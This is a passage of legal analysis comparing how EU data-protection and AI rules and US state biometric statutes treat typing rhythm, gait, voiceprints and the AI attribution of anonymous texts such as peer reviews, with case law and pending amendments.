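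The answer for the voice would change if the chatbot used outside records. Suppose it searches the web, finds talks by ten likely speakers and compares their voices with the recording. In 2025 the Commission doubted that the matches from a web search for a face would form a database. The 2026 example of the reverse image search suggests that it is now more willing to treat such matches as one. A company that gives a model a folder of named voice samples clearly has a reference database. Zhang and Zhang's system for identifying journalists also had one, made up of earlier articles, and falls outside the Act's definition only because the Commission does not regard text as biometric.

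The database requirement applies only to identification. A general model that infers religion from someone's voice can meet the definition of categorisation, and one that infers anger can meet the definition of emotion recognition, without comparing the speaker with any particular person. The GDPR has no database requirement, so naming the speaker from memory could fall under its ban on biometric processing even if it is not remote identification under the AI Act.

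### The timetable

The bans in Article 5(1)(f) to (h) have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules for biometrics were due to apply in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms in an October 2026 update. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the most consequential change in the amendment. The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking systems.

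The guidelines on high-risk systems are also unfinished. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, extended the consultation to 23 July, and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of 5 December, the Commission does not appear to have done so, and the reference to stylometry could still change. Even the final text will not bind courts, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

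Until December 2027, Ana's employer can buy a system that searches everyone's typing templates even if its provider has not met the Act's high-risk requirements, but the GDPR already applies to the search.

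## BIPA's closed list and the American laws that name keystrokes and gait

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA, protects a short list of bodily measurements that does not include typing rhythm. If Ana worked in Chicago, her employer could therefore search everyone's typing templates to find who wrote the rude message without breaking BIPA.

### What the list covers

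BIPA defines a biometric identifier by a list: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of "hand or face geometry". The definition has no general description that a lawyer could argue covers something new, unlike the European definitions, which describe a type of data and then give examples.

The next sentence lists things that are not identifiers, including "writing samples, written signatures, photographs", demographic data, tattoo descriptions and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour. Later sentences exclude various medical samples and images. Since "writing samples" appears beside signatures, the legislators probably had handwriting in mind, but the words are broad enough to cover typed text too. An unsigned review would not be on the list of identifiers even without this exclusion.

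BIPA also protects "biometric information", meaning any information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual", however a company captures, converts or stores it. A company that turns a fingerprint into a number therefore can't escape the law by keeping only the number. The information must still come from a listed identifier, and the definition leaves out anything derived from the excluded items. A stylometric profile built from someone's old reviews isn't covered, because writing samples are not a listed identifier and are among the excluded items.

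Data that a program extracts from an excluded item is not always excluded. Since *Rivera v. Google* in 2017, several federal judges have accepted that BIPA can cover face measurements taken from a photograph, even though it excludes the photograph itself, because the law lists scans of face geometry separately. The same argument doesn't work for prose, because nothing a program extracts from a text is on the list.

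The four test traces are easier to sort here than under either European law:

- **Typing rhythm** is outside. Ana types with her hands, but a scan of hand geometry measures the hand's shape, and key timings don't.
- **Gait on video** is outside. If the man in the station turned round and software measured his face, that scan would be covered.
- **A recorded voice** is outside as a recording and inside once someone makes a voiceprint from it. A transcript of the meeting is outside, even if a model could name the speaker from it.
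- **An unsigned text** is outside.

BIPA requires a company to tell the speaker in writing, before it collects her voiceprint, that it is doing so, why and for how long, and to get her written release. The company must publish a schedule for destroying such data within three years of her last contact with it. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the voiceprint, even with her consent. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Those who win can recover legal fees on top of damages.

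BIPA also has exemptions, including one for financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, held that this kind of exemption also protected a company that supplied voice recognition to a financial planning firm, according to ISBA's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). BIPA therefore does not apply to an Illinois bank that recognises its customers by voice.

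### Data that cannot identify anyone

Data of a kind that BIPA lists can still fall outside the Act if it can't identify a person. The leading decision is *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. A feature called Tag Suggestions looked for faces in each photo, cropped and straightened them, and tried to turn each one into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, and suggested a name if it found a match. It deleted the signature immediately, whether or not there was a match.

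The trial judge had ruled for Facebook because the company could not get consent from every stranger in a photo. The appeals judges rejected that reasoning. BIPA protects the data of "a person" as well as "a customer", so people who have never dealt with a company can sue it. This could matter to someone who has never used a chatbot but is recognised by a model, provided the data are on BIPA's list.

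Zellmer lost anyway, over the meaning of "identifier". He argued that BIPA covers every scan of face geometry because the definition lists them. The judges replied that an identifier, in ordinary English, is something that identifies, and that everything on the list can single out one person, so a scan that can't do so is not an identifier. Meta's evidence was that nobody, including its own engineers, could identify a person from the numbers. Zellmer pointed out that the numbers could be used to predict age and gender, but gender only narrows the possible people by about half, and the software had once matched him to a woman.

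This result is slightly strange, because the same kind of signature did lead to a name for Facebook's own users. Facebook had no stored template to compare with Zellmer's signature. A fingerprint on a glass also identifies nobody until someone has another print to compare it with, yet fingerprints are plainly on BIPA's list.

It is unclear whether a voiceprint or face scan is an identifier whenever anyone with the right records could identify a person from it, or only when the defendant could. The law firm Mintz (2024) reads *Zellmer* as leaving room for a claim when the company cannot identify the plaintiff, provided that the data are an identifier. But much of the evidence that decided the case was about what Facebook could do.

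Trial judges in Illinois have disagreed about when face data are identifying enough for BIPA to cover them. In 2022 one dismissed a suit over passport-photo software at CVS, a pharmacy chain, because the customers had not alleged that CVS could work out who they were. The claim went ahead after they added that they had given CVS their names and e-mail addresses. In 2024 another judge held that BIPA did not cover Samsung's photo app because it could recognise faces without identifying individuals, as Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (2024) reports. In an older case about Apple's Photos app, *Hazlitt v. Apple*, the judge had held that BIPA applies if the data could be used to identify someone, whether or not Apple used them that way. The Ninth Circuit relied on *Hazlitt*, but *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's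 blog, points out that courts do not ordinarily treat the Ninth Circuit as the leading authority on an Illinois statute. When the Samsung case reached the Seventh Circuit, the judges assumed without deciding that the face templates were biometric.

On either view, the identification test can only exclude data from BIPA. A court first asks whether the data are on the list, then whether they can identify someone, and both answers must be yes. Ana's typing template would therefore fall outside the law even if her employer's software never made a mistake. Claude Fable 5.2 named more than half of the ICML reviewers from their reviews, but that result is irrelevant under BIPA. Better models could still extend the law's reach for voices and faces, because a string of numbers derived from a voice or face that identified nobody in 2024 may identify somebody later.

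### Transcribing a voice or recognising it

Voice is the only tested trace for which a general model could come under BIPA, and the cases mostly depend on whether a system identifies the speaker or only the words spoken.

In early 2020, Shannon Carpenter ordered food from an AI voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois. He sued, alleging that the assistant collected customers' voiceprints and used them, along with licence plates, to recognise returning customers. In a January 2022 ruling, *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* (published by FindLaw), Judge Charles Norgle adopted the Illinois attorney general's view that a voiceprint is a record of mechanical measurement, which a simple recording is not. He also held that pitch, volume, accent or speech pattern alone is not a voiceprint, because none of them can uniquely identify a person by itself.

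Norgle still let the main claim go ahead. Software that understands an order has to analyse speech in a way that a tape recorder doesn't, and Carpenter had alleged that McDonald's identified individual customers. In a footnote, the judge added that collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used" to identify someone is enough, even if the company never uses it that way. He warned that the evidence might show the system couldn't identify anyone.

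The court never ruled on that evidence. McDonald's sought judgment on the ground that its system recognised speech but could not recognise speakers, and shortly afterwards both sides agreed to drop the case, according to Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023). Jones Day represented McDonald's, so its account is partisan, though the timing suggests that the argument was good.

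Meta has had less success with a similar defence. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a Facebook and Messenger user alleges that the company took voiceprints from voice messages. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that Judge Susan Illston, in California, let the suit proceed in 2024, partly because statements in a Meta patent made it plausible that the company collected voiceprints. In May 2026 she refused to end the case before trial. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, the plaintiff had evidence that Meta's systems could link recordings to people through probabilistic matching and connections between accounts. Illston also rejected the argument that a voice must be formally enrolled before it can yield a voiceprint.

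Illston's ruling decides only that there is a triable issue, but it matters for general models, which enrol nobody. If one of them identified the unnamed speaker from the audio of the meeting, the lack of an enrolment step would not be a defence under her reasoning. The plaintiff would still have to show that a voiceprint existed, most likely in the model's temporary internal numbers. The company could reply, as Meta did about face signatures, that those numbers are meaningless outside the system, but that reply would be weaker after the system had named the speaker.

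The newer suits are about AI tools used in meetings. In December 2025 a woman named Cruz sued Fireflies.AI, whose assistant joins video calls to record and transcribe them, after she attended an online meeting hosted by an Illinois nonprofit (Workplace Privacy Report, *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*, 2026). She alleges that the assistant stores voiceprints of everyone present, including people with no Fireflies account. Her complaint cites a "Speaker Recognition" function that the company advertises as telling speakers apart (Epstein Becker Green, *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*). Top Class Actions (2026) describes a second suit against Fireflies, and AI CERTs' *Voiceprints Lawsuit Targets Microsoft Teams Audio* describes a February 2026 suit against Microsoft over transcription in Teams.

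The Teams suit objects to diarisation, the step that splits a recording by speaker. The software typically groups stretches of speech that sound alike, so that a transcript can show "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Whether this involves a voiceprint under BIPA probably depends on the dispute about ability to identify people. Labels that hold only within one meeting resemble the groups in Samsung's photo app, which put pictures of the same face together without identifying the person. But meeting software often has a list of invited participants and their accounts, which makes it easy to put a name to "Speaker 2". Illston's reasoning would favour the plaintiffs, while the 2024 Samsung ruling would favour the companies.

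Musicians have brought proposed class actions in Illinois against Google and the music generators Suno and Udio over alleged use of their voiceprints, relying on BIPA instead of copyright, according to *Illinois BIPA Suits Target Voice Data* (2026). These suits could give judges an early chance to decide whether training a model on recordings counts as collecting voiceprints. A developer would presumably argue that training doesn't produce a separate measurement of any one singer. The same question can't arise for text because BIPA's closed list doesn't cover writing.

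### Selling a tool that can do it

Even if software on Ana's phone makes a voiceprint or face template, the company that wrote the software has to comply with BIPA only if it "possesses", collects, captures or otherwise obtains the data. In several recent decisions, courts have read those words fairly narrowly.

Kathleen deGrasse bought a Hyundai Santa Fe in July 2024 and learned about its driver-monitoring camera when her arm blocked it and a warning appeared. The camera watches the driver's eyes, and the car displays an alert if, for instance, the driver looks away from the road for more than three seconds at over 20 kilometres an hour. When deGrasse tried to turn the feature off, the car also disabled cruise control. She sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case, *DeGrasse v. Hyundai Motor America*, in May 2025.

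Judge Matthew Kennelly found nothing in her complaint to suggest that Hyundai had ever obtained the data. She had alleged that a dealer could retrieve it by plugging into the car's computer, and that owners could not uninstall the system. He held that controlling whether the feature exists is different from collecting what it records. He did not need to decide whether measurements of a driver's eyes are biometric.

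The Seventh Circuit took the same view in August 2026 in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, which FindLaw reproduces. Samsung's Gallery app makes a template of every face in a user's photos and groups the pictures by person. The judges held that all the verbs in BIPA require some control over the data. They compared the app to a camera lucida, a prism that projects an image of a sitter onto paper for an artist to trace. The artist captures the sitter's features, but the firm that sold the prism has no control over the artist's portfolio. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the templates left their phones, or that Samsung could view, change or use them.

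The comparison works well for who holds the data but less well for who decides to measure anything. An artist chooses to draw a face, but according to the complaint, Samsung's app automatically scanned the faces in customers' photographs, and customers could not turn the scanning off. The judge in *Hazlitt* had found similar facts about Apple's software enough for a claim. The Seventh Circuit instead followed cases that went the other way, including an Illinois appeals court's decision that a user of Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking captures her own data, with the phone as her tool.

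Suppliers do not always win. *Class BIPA Case Over Truck Driver Monitoring Products Survives Dismissal Motion* (Mealey's, 2024) reports that a supplier of cameras that track truckers' behaviour failed to get a claim dismissed. A suit over Apple's Photos app became a class action in June 2026, two months before the Samsung decision (Mealey's, *1 Class, 2 Subclasses Certified In Apple Biometric Data Class Action Case*, 2026). DeGrasse's appeal appears to be undecided. *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* (Bott, 2026) reports that the judges at the February 2026 hearing seemed sceptical that Hyundai controlled anything, but one suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might have to answer the question.

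WLF (2026), a commentary by lawyers from Mayer Brown, advises companies to keep biometric data on the user's device, where the companies cannot access them. For a general model, the legal consequences of the same ability therefore depend on where the model runs. If a user uploads the meeting recording to a chatbot on the company's servers and the system makes a voiceprint there, the company would have trouble arguing that it has no control over the voiceprint. If she instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her laptop, its developer is in much the same position as the maker of the prism.

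In that case, she collects the voiceprint. BIPA counts "any individual" as a private entity and, unlike the GDPR, has no general exemption for household use. Read literally, it requires someone at home to notify a speaker in writing and get a signed release before identifying the voice, which is impossible without already knowing who the speaker is.

### Texas, California and Washington

Texas has nearly the same list as Illinois, including voiceprints, so its law does not cover typing, gait or prose either. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, but the sums involved can be large. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a filing in a newer voiceprint suit against the company. An AI law that Texas passed in 2025 added an exemption for developing, training and offering AI models, unless someone uses or deploys the system to uniquely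 identify a particular person. A model that can recognise voices is therefore exempt in Texas until someone uses it for that purpose.

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines biometric information much more broadly than BIPA does, as a person's physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics. Its examples include "keystroke patterns or rhythms", "gait patterns or rhythms", and voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint. But these characteristics count only if a business uses them, or intends to use them, to establish who someone is. The 2018 version covered characteristics that *can be used* for that purpose, but voters replaced this capability test with a use test in a 2020 ballot measure.

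Under the current wording, an employer in Los Angeles that searched typing templates for the author of the rude message would be handling biometric information. The shopping site that guesses Ana's age from her typing would not be, as long as it did not intend to identify her. The law's examples are not exhaustive, so a lawyer could argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic and that a business uses it to establish identity when attributing an unsigned review. The choice of examples somewhat supports the reply that legislators were thinking of bodies and movements.

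California's broader definition comes with weaker protection. Californians can ask a business what it holds about them, have much of it deleted, and limit some uses of sensitive data, including biometric processing that uniquely identifies them. The business generally doesn't need their consent first, and they can sue it only over certain data breaches. MLex reports that in a case about Illinois residents, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused Meta's request to apply the California statute instead of BIPA because BIPA protects them better.

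Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 also names keystroke and gait patterns "that contain identifying information". Data count as biometric if they identify a consumer, alone or in combination with other data, whatever the company intended. The statute treats biometric data as a form of health data, so a typing pattern can count as health data even if it reveals no illness. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs them to provide something the person asked for, and people can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The Act doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it doesn't cover Ana's office log-in or the speaker at the work meeting.

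| Trace | Illinois and Texas | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's typing rhythm on a shopping site | Outside | Covered if the site uses it, or means to, to establish who she is | Covered if it identifies her |
| Gait on video | Outside | Covered if a business uses the man's walk, or means to, to establish who he is | Covered if software measures his walk and the result identifies him |
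| Recorded voice from the work meeting | Covered once someone makes a voiceprint that can identify her | Covered if a voiceprint could be extracted and a business uses the recording to establish who she is | Outside, because she was there as an employee |
| Unsigned text | Outside | Arguable | Arguable |

Colorado's definition comes closest to covering a model's ability to recognise writers. Under amendments in force since July 2025, a biometric identifier is data that a company generates by technological processing of someone's biological, physical or behavioural characteristics and that *can* be processed to identify that person uniquely. Its examples end with "other unique biological, physical, or behavioral patterns or characteristics". If writing style counts as a behavioural characteristic, a company that kept a stylometric profile of the reviewer would hold a biometric identifier even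 if it had never tried to name him. A model's weights would be harder to fit within the definition, because it requires data about a particular person.

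## When an unsigned text becomes personal data

The biometric rules may never cover the unsigned review, because their definitions are disputed or closed on both sides of the Atlantic. The GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data are much broader and do not depend on whether prose is a form of behaviour. If the reviewer is identifiable, anyone who handles his review professionally needs a legal basis for doing so. They must also keep it secure, keep it no longer than necessary, and normally respect his rights to see it, correct it or have it erased.

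### A test that moves with technology

Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used", by the controller or by someone else, to identify them directly or indirectly. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors, including the time and money identification takes, the technology available at the time of the processing, and technological developments.

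Recital 26 of the GDPR mainly tests whether the writer of an unsigned text could be identified. Nobody needs to have tried, but a method that exists only in theory is not enough. The recital sets no fixed threshold, so more texts meet the test as identification gets cheaper.

The GDPR counts storage as processing, so anyone who keeps a text has to judge whether it is personal data by the technology available now, not when the text arrived. A stored text can therefore become personal data even if nobody changes it.

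### The same archive in 2016 and 2026

Suppose a journal gives a university library 10,000 old reviews for historians to study. The journal removes the names and keeps the list of reviewers to itself. In 2016, identifying a reviewer from the text would have required a specialist in stylometry, a list of suspects and samples of each suspect's writing. At ten hours per review and €50 an hour, identifying everyone would have cost €5 million and taken one person about 55 years. A few reviewers would still have been easy to identify because they cited their own papers, but a careful librarian would have removed those reviews. The library could reasonably have called the rest anonymous and put them online.

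In 2026, a visitor to the library's website could try to identify the reviewers with a short program that sends each review to a general model. At ten cents a review, the whole job would cost €1,000 and could finish overnight, and an annoyed author might well pay to identify a single reviewer. If the reviews resembled those from ICML 2020, Claude Fable 5.2 would name about 5,500 of the writers correctly. The two prices are invented, but they differ by a factor of 5,000, so the conclusion would hold even if both were far off.

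Meanwhile, the library has only kept the file. It can't easily tell which reviewers are affected. Someone who has published almost nothing is hardly more identifiable than in 2016, so their reviews may still be anonymous. But to separate the two groups, the library would itself have to try to identify thousands of people who never expected it. It is safer to treat the whole archive as personal data.

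The consequences are manageable. The GDPR allows long storage for research with safeguards, and it lets a controller publish a general notice when informing each person would take disproportionate effort. Article 11 does not require the library to identify reviewers just so that they can exercise their rights. A reviewer who wants his review deleted can write in and show which one is his. Leaving everything on an open website would be much harder to defend, so the library would probably have to limit access to researchers who promise not to identify anyone.

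Critics complain, as in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), that authorities have interpreted the GDPR into a "law of everything". That complaint seems stronger if any prose that a model might attribute is personal data. But a signed article has always been personal data about its author, and libraries have coped with that. An unsigned text whose writer is easy to find would have the same status.

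### Whose means count

The library might answer that it would never run such a program and that what strangers can do is not its concern. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with this kind of argument twice.

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing the IP addresses of their visitors. His address changed with each connection, and only his internet provider could link it to him. In October 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, that such an address was still personal data for the government if it had legal means of obtaining the provider's information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. No single person has to hold all the information needed for identification. But a means of identification counts only if it is reasonably likely to be used, which it isn't if the law prohibits it or if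 it takes so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

The second case, *EDPS v SRB*, was about written comments. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on its decisions. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them.

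In September 2025 the Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. A peer review consists largely of opinions, so it is information about the reviewer. The Court also held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking with other information. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arises when a controller collects the data and depends on what the controller knows.

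In the archive example, the journal is in the SRB's position. It keeps the list of names, so the reviews have always been personal data in its hands. The library is in Deloitte's position, and a general model now gives it a way to identify writers without that list. The Court did not consider language models. Most former shareholders of a Spanish bank are probably not published writers whom a model would recognise, but journal reviewers often are.

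The Court also repeated an earlier ruling that impersonal data can become personal when their holder makes them available to people who have the means to identify someone. The data are then personal for those recipients and indirectly for the holder. A library that puts reviews on the open web makes them available to everybody.

It matters most whose means of identification count when the parties' means are unequal. In Breyer, the internet provider had records that the government lacked, and the SRB had a key that Deloitte lacked. General models reduce this inequality because the library, the scientist and a stranger can all buy access to the same model, though they still differ in how likely they are to use it.

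Under *Breyer*, a text can fall outside the definition of personal data if the law prohibits the means of identifying its author. A lawyer for the library could therefore argue that the review is not personal data, because the scientist may have no lawful reason to identify her reviewer. But the prohibition would have to come from a law other than the GDPR, because if the review is not personal data, the GDPR does not apply to it and cannot prohibit the identification. The EU's rules on the reuse of health records, for instance, forbid recipients to try to re-identify patients, whereas the secrecy of peer review rests mostly on custom and journal policy. Even a legal ban helps only if it makes the risk of identification small in practice, which is doubtful when someone can break it in a minute at home.

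### Texts that reveal sensitive facts

Some unsigned texts are also special category data, whatever a court decides about writing style. In August 2022 the Court ruled in case C-184/20 on a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name doesn't state it directly. The Court held that publishing data from which readers can deduce such facts is processing special category data.

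An unsigned post in a forum for people with depression is a story about an unknown person as long as nobody can identify the writer. Once a model can name the writer, the post becomes health data about an identifiable person, and Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing it unless an exception applies. The exception for data that someone has manifestly made public is a poor fit, because the writer published the story without revealing their identity.

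In a 2024 case about medicines ordered online, the Court accepted that customers' orders were health data even though the customers were only probably buying for themselves. By the same reasoning, a name that a model gives with 60% confidence may also be personal data. If the law exempted uncertain results, people who unmask others would benefit.

These rulings have the drawback that the ban on processing sensitive data can cover almost anyone's collected writing, because it reveals something about their health, religion or politics. In 2023 the Court held that the ban covers a whole set of data collected together if it contains even one sensitive item that the collector can't separate out. A forum archive is therefore riskier to hold than the peer reviews, which are mostly about methods and statistics.

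### Who answers for the name

The GDPR places most duties on the controller. When someone asks a chatbot who wrote a text, several parties could be the controller, and no court has yet decided which of them is. The table shows the most likely position under existing law.

| Who asks, and how | Who answers for the identification |
|---|---|
| A private person, through a chatbot | The company running the chatbot, if it counts as a controller |
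| A private person, with a downloaded model on a laptop | Probably nobody |
| The scientist, about a review of her paper, through her own chatbot account | The scientist, and probably the company too |
| University staff investigating a complaint, under a business contract | The university, with the company acting on its behalf |
| A firm that sells the unmasking of anonymous critics | The firm |

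The first two rows follow from the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activities. The GDPR does not apply to a man who asks a model whether his former wife wrote an unsigned post about their marriage. If he then harasses her, criminal law applies. He loses this exemption if he publishes her name on an open website, because the Court held in 2003 that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues online.

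The scientist's question concerns her work, so she is probably a controller. Her most plausible legal basis is legitimate interest, which requires a genuine interest, a real need for the processing, and a balance that does not favour the other person. Curiosity is a weak interest when the reviewer was promised anonymity. Suspecting that he had a conflict of interest is a stronger one, but she can report that to the editor, who already knows his name, so she doesn't need the model. She would also normally have to tell the reviewer within a month that she holds this information about him and where she got it, which few people who unmask a reviewer will do.

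Naming the wrong person as the author of an unsigned text creates duties towards that person. A statement that Professor X wrote a spiteful review is information about Professor X even if it is false. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, makes this point in its draft *Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection in the context of LLM-based systems* (12 May 2026), which interpret Convention 108, an international data protection treaty. Under the draft, generated statements can be personal data if they relate to an identifiable person and affect their rights, reputation or interests. Someone wrongly named can therefore demand a correction, but only if they find out.

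In 2014 the Court held that Google was a controller when it listed search results for a person's name, although other people had written the pages and the user had typed the query. The Court rejected an argument similar to one a chatbot company could make, that it only supplies a tool and the user chooses to look for a name. In 2019 the Court added that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means dealing with requests to remove results. A court could similarly require chatbot companies to stop naming a person who objects.

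Desai and colleagues' refusal figures support the case against the companies, since Claude Fable 5.2 declined to answer far more often through Claude Code than through the developer interface. A company that can change the refusal rate that much has considerable influence over how the processing happens, even if the user chooses the purpose.

The Council of Europe's draft also assigns responsibility to deployers that build services on other companies' models, depending on how much influence they have over the processing. A reviewing platform that added a general model to its editorial software could not simply refer complaints to the model's developer. The draft is less helpful about users. It describes them as people whose rights need protection, and acknowledges the danger that they might use a model against somebody else only in a footnote, which cites the February 2026 experiments with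 Hacker News and LinkedIn profiles.

### Is the model itself personal data?

The developer is a controller when it collects people's writing and trains a model on it. Whether it remains responsible after training depends partly on whether the finished model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data because it stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, not records about people.

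The European Data Protection Board took a more cautious view in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Under the opinion, authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model and of someone obtaining such data through questions, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must document why it thinks the model passes, including how the model withstood known attacks.

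The Board took the phrase about means from recital 26, so it applies the same capability test to a model's weights instead of an archive. A general model that can give a short biography of a living scientist already seems to fail that test. The experiment with imitated Reddit users adds a less familiar kind of information, a person's writing style. Getting a model to reproduce that style from a username looks like obtaining personal data through a question, though it worked only for some accounts. A developer could reply that an imitation contains no facts about anybody, and the Board did not discuss writing style.

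Whether a model's weights contain personal data matters much more for downloaded models than for chatbots. Even if a chatbot's model is anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR applies to personal data that someone processes when using it, such as a review in a scientist's prompt and the name in the reply. But a man who runs a downloaded model on his laptop to find out who wrote a post about his marriage is exempt from the GDPR, and the developer never sees his question. Under Recital 18, the GDPR would still apply to the developer only if it was itself a controller or processor. If the weights contain personal data, distributing them is processing, and the developer needs a legal basis. If they don't, nobody is responsible under the GDPR for the identification.

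The Board also said that a company deploying a model trained by another developer should first make an appropriate assessment of whether the training was lawful, if the model still contains personal data. This includes businesses that adopt open-weight models. The opinion does not cover special category data, so it does not settle how a developer should treat the sensitive posts in its training text.

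The Council of Europe's draft goes further, recognising that an impact assessment may find certain "model capabilities" incompatible with the Convention even with safeguards. In that case, the organisation should redesign the system, stop the processing or exclude the capability from the intended use. The draft does not list such capabilities.

### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of personal data

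In November 2025, the European Commission proposed two packages of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The one on data would change the GDPR's definition of personal data and is still under negotiation. The one on AI became law in July 2026.

The Commission's new paragraph for Article 4(1), which IAPP (2026) reproduces, would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds the information. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means *it* was reasonably likely to use. It also would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. The Commission presented this as taking the SRB ruling into account.

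It would have gone further than the ruling by allowing the library to argue that it was never likely to question a model about its reviewers, and that the abilities of its website's visitors were irrelevant. The library could then have published all 10,000 reviews without applying the GDPR. Each visitor who ran the program would have been processing personal data, but the library would have had no duty to protect the reviewers, even though only it could protect them all at once.

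The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to Lexgo's summary, they objected that a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not, and warned that controllers might arrange their affairs to escape the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* adds that if the same file is personal data for one company but not for the next, everyone in the chain has to track its status and reassess it whenever someone combines or transfers it. Part of this problem already exists under the SRB ruling, but the proposal would have made it worse.

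The Council deleted the Commission's paragraph from its first compromise text in February, but member states were divided. Germany wanted the law to include the SRB ruling's idea of "relative anonymity" (Council of the EU, *German Proposal on Drafting Language*, 2026). In comments compiled in March, Austria welcomed keeping the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to keep working on a new one (Council of the EU, 2026).

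On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position, which keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Other accounts are less categorical. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a relative definition supported by a new article on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or otherwise separating data from the information that identifies people). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the definition stays the same only on the surface.

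The accounts are compatible because the Court had already made the definition partly relative. A June draft of the position, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), includes a paragraph on the case that the Commission wanted to leave out, in which someone passes pseudonymised data to a third party who "possesses or can obtain" means of identifying people. Under its recital 27a, non-personal data can become personal in the hands of such a recipient, both for the recipient and for whoever passed them on. If the final law follows that draft, the library would have to consider its visitors, nearly all of whom can obtain a chatbot account. The draft also gives the European Data Protection Board the task of explaining which techniques make people unidentifiable. For text, its explanation would have to cover much more than removing names.

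### Checking identity and training models

The package would also add an exception to the ban on processing biometric data. The Commission proposed to allow verification when the person has sole control of the biometric data or of the means needed for the check, such as a template stored on their own phone. According to EDRi, the Council's first draft limited this to one-to-one checks that EU or national law authorises with safeguards. EDRi still wanted the whole exception removed because it might make biometric log-ins routine. The June draft adds that controllers should, where possible, prioritise methods that need no biometric data.

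If the exception becomes law, it will be hard to argue that the ban never covered verification, because nobody would need an exception from a ban that did not apply. This would weaken Bygrave and Tosoni's reading. Ana's employer could not rely on the Commission's version if the employer kept her typing template on its own server and controlled access to it. Under the Council's version, the employer would also need a law that permits such log-ins. Neither version would help anyone trying to find out who wrote a rude message or an unsigned review, because such a search is not a one-to-one check.

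The provisions on AI training affect writers more directly. The Council's position would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. In *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls this a general permission without real safeguards. The June draft was milder than that, because its recitals kept the ordinary balancing of companies' interests against people's rights, and Rudl reports that the agreed text keeps a right to object. That right has limited value to a writer whose old posts have already been used to train a model.

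A separate exception would cover sensitive data that remain in a model by accident. Under the recitals of the June draft, a developer that finds such data should remove them. If removal would mean rebuilding the model, the developer should instead protect the data from being "used to infer outputs" or disclosed. If a court decided that writing style is biometric data, this rule would come close to requiring developers to stop models from naming people by their style. The exception would not cover sensitive data that users enter themselves, such as a post from a depression forum pasted into a chatbot.

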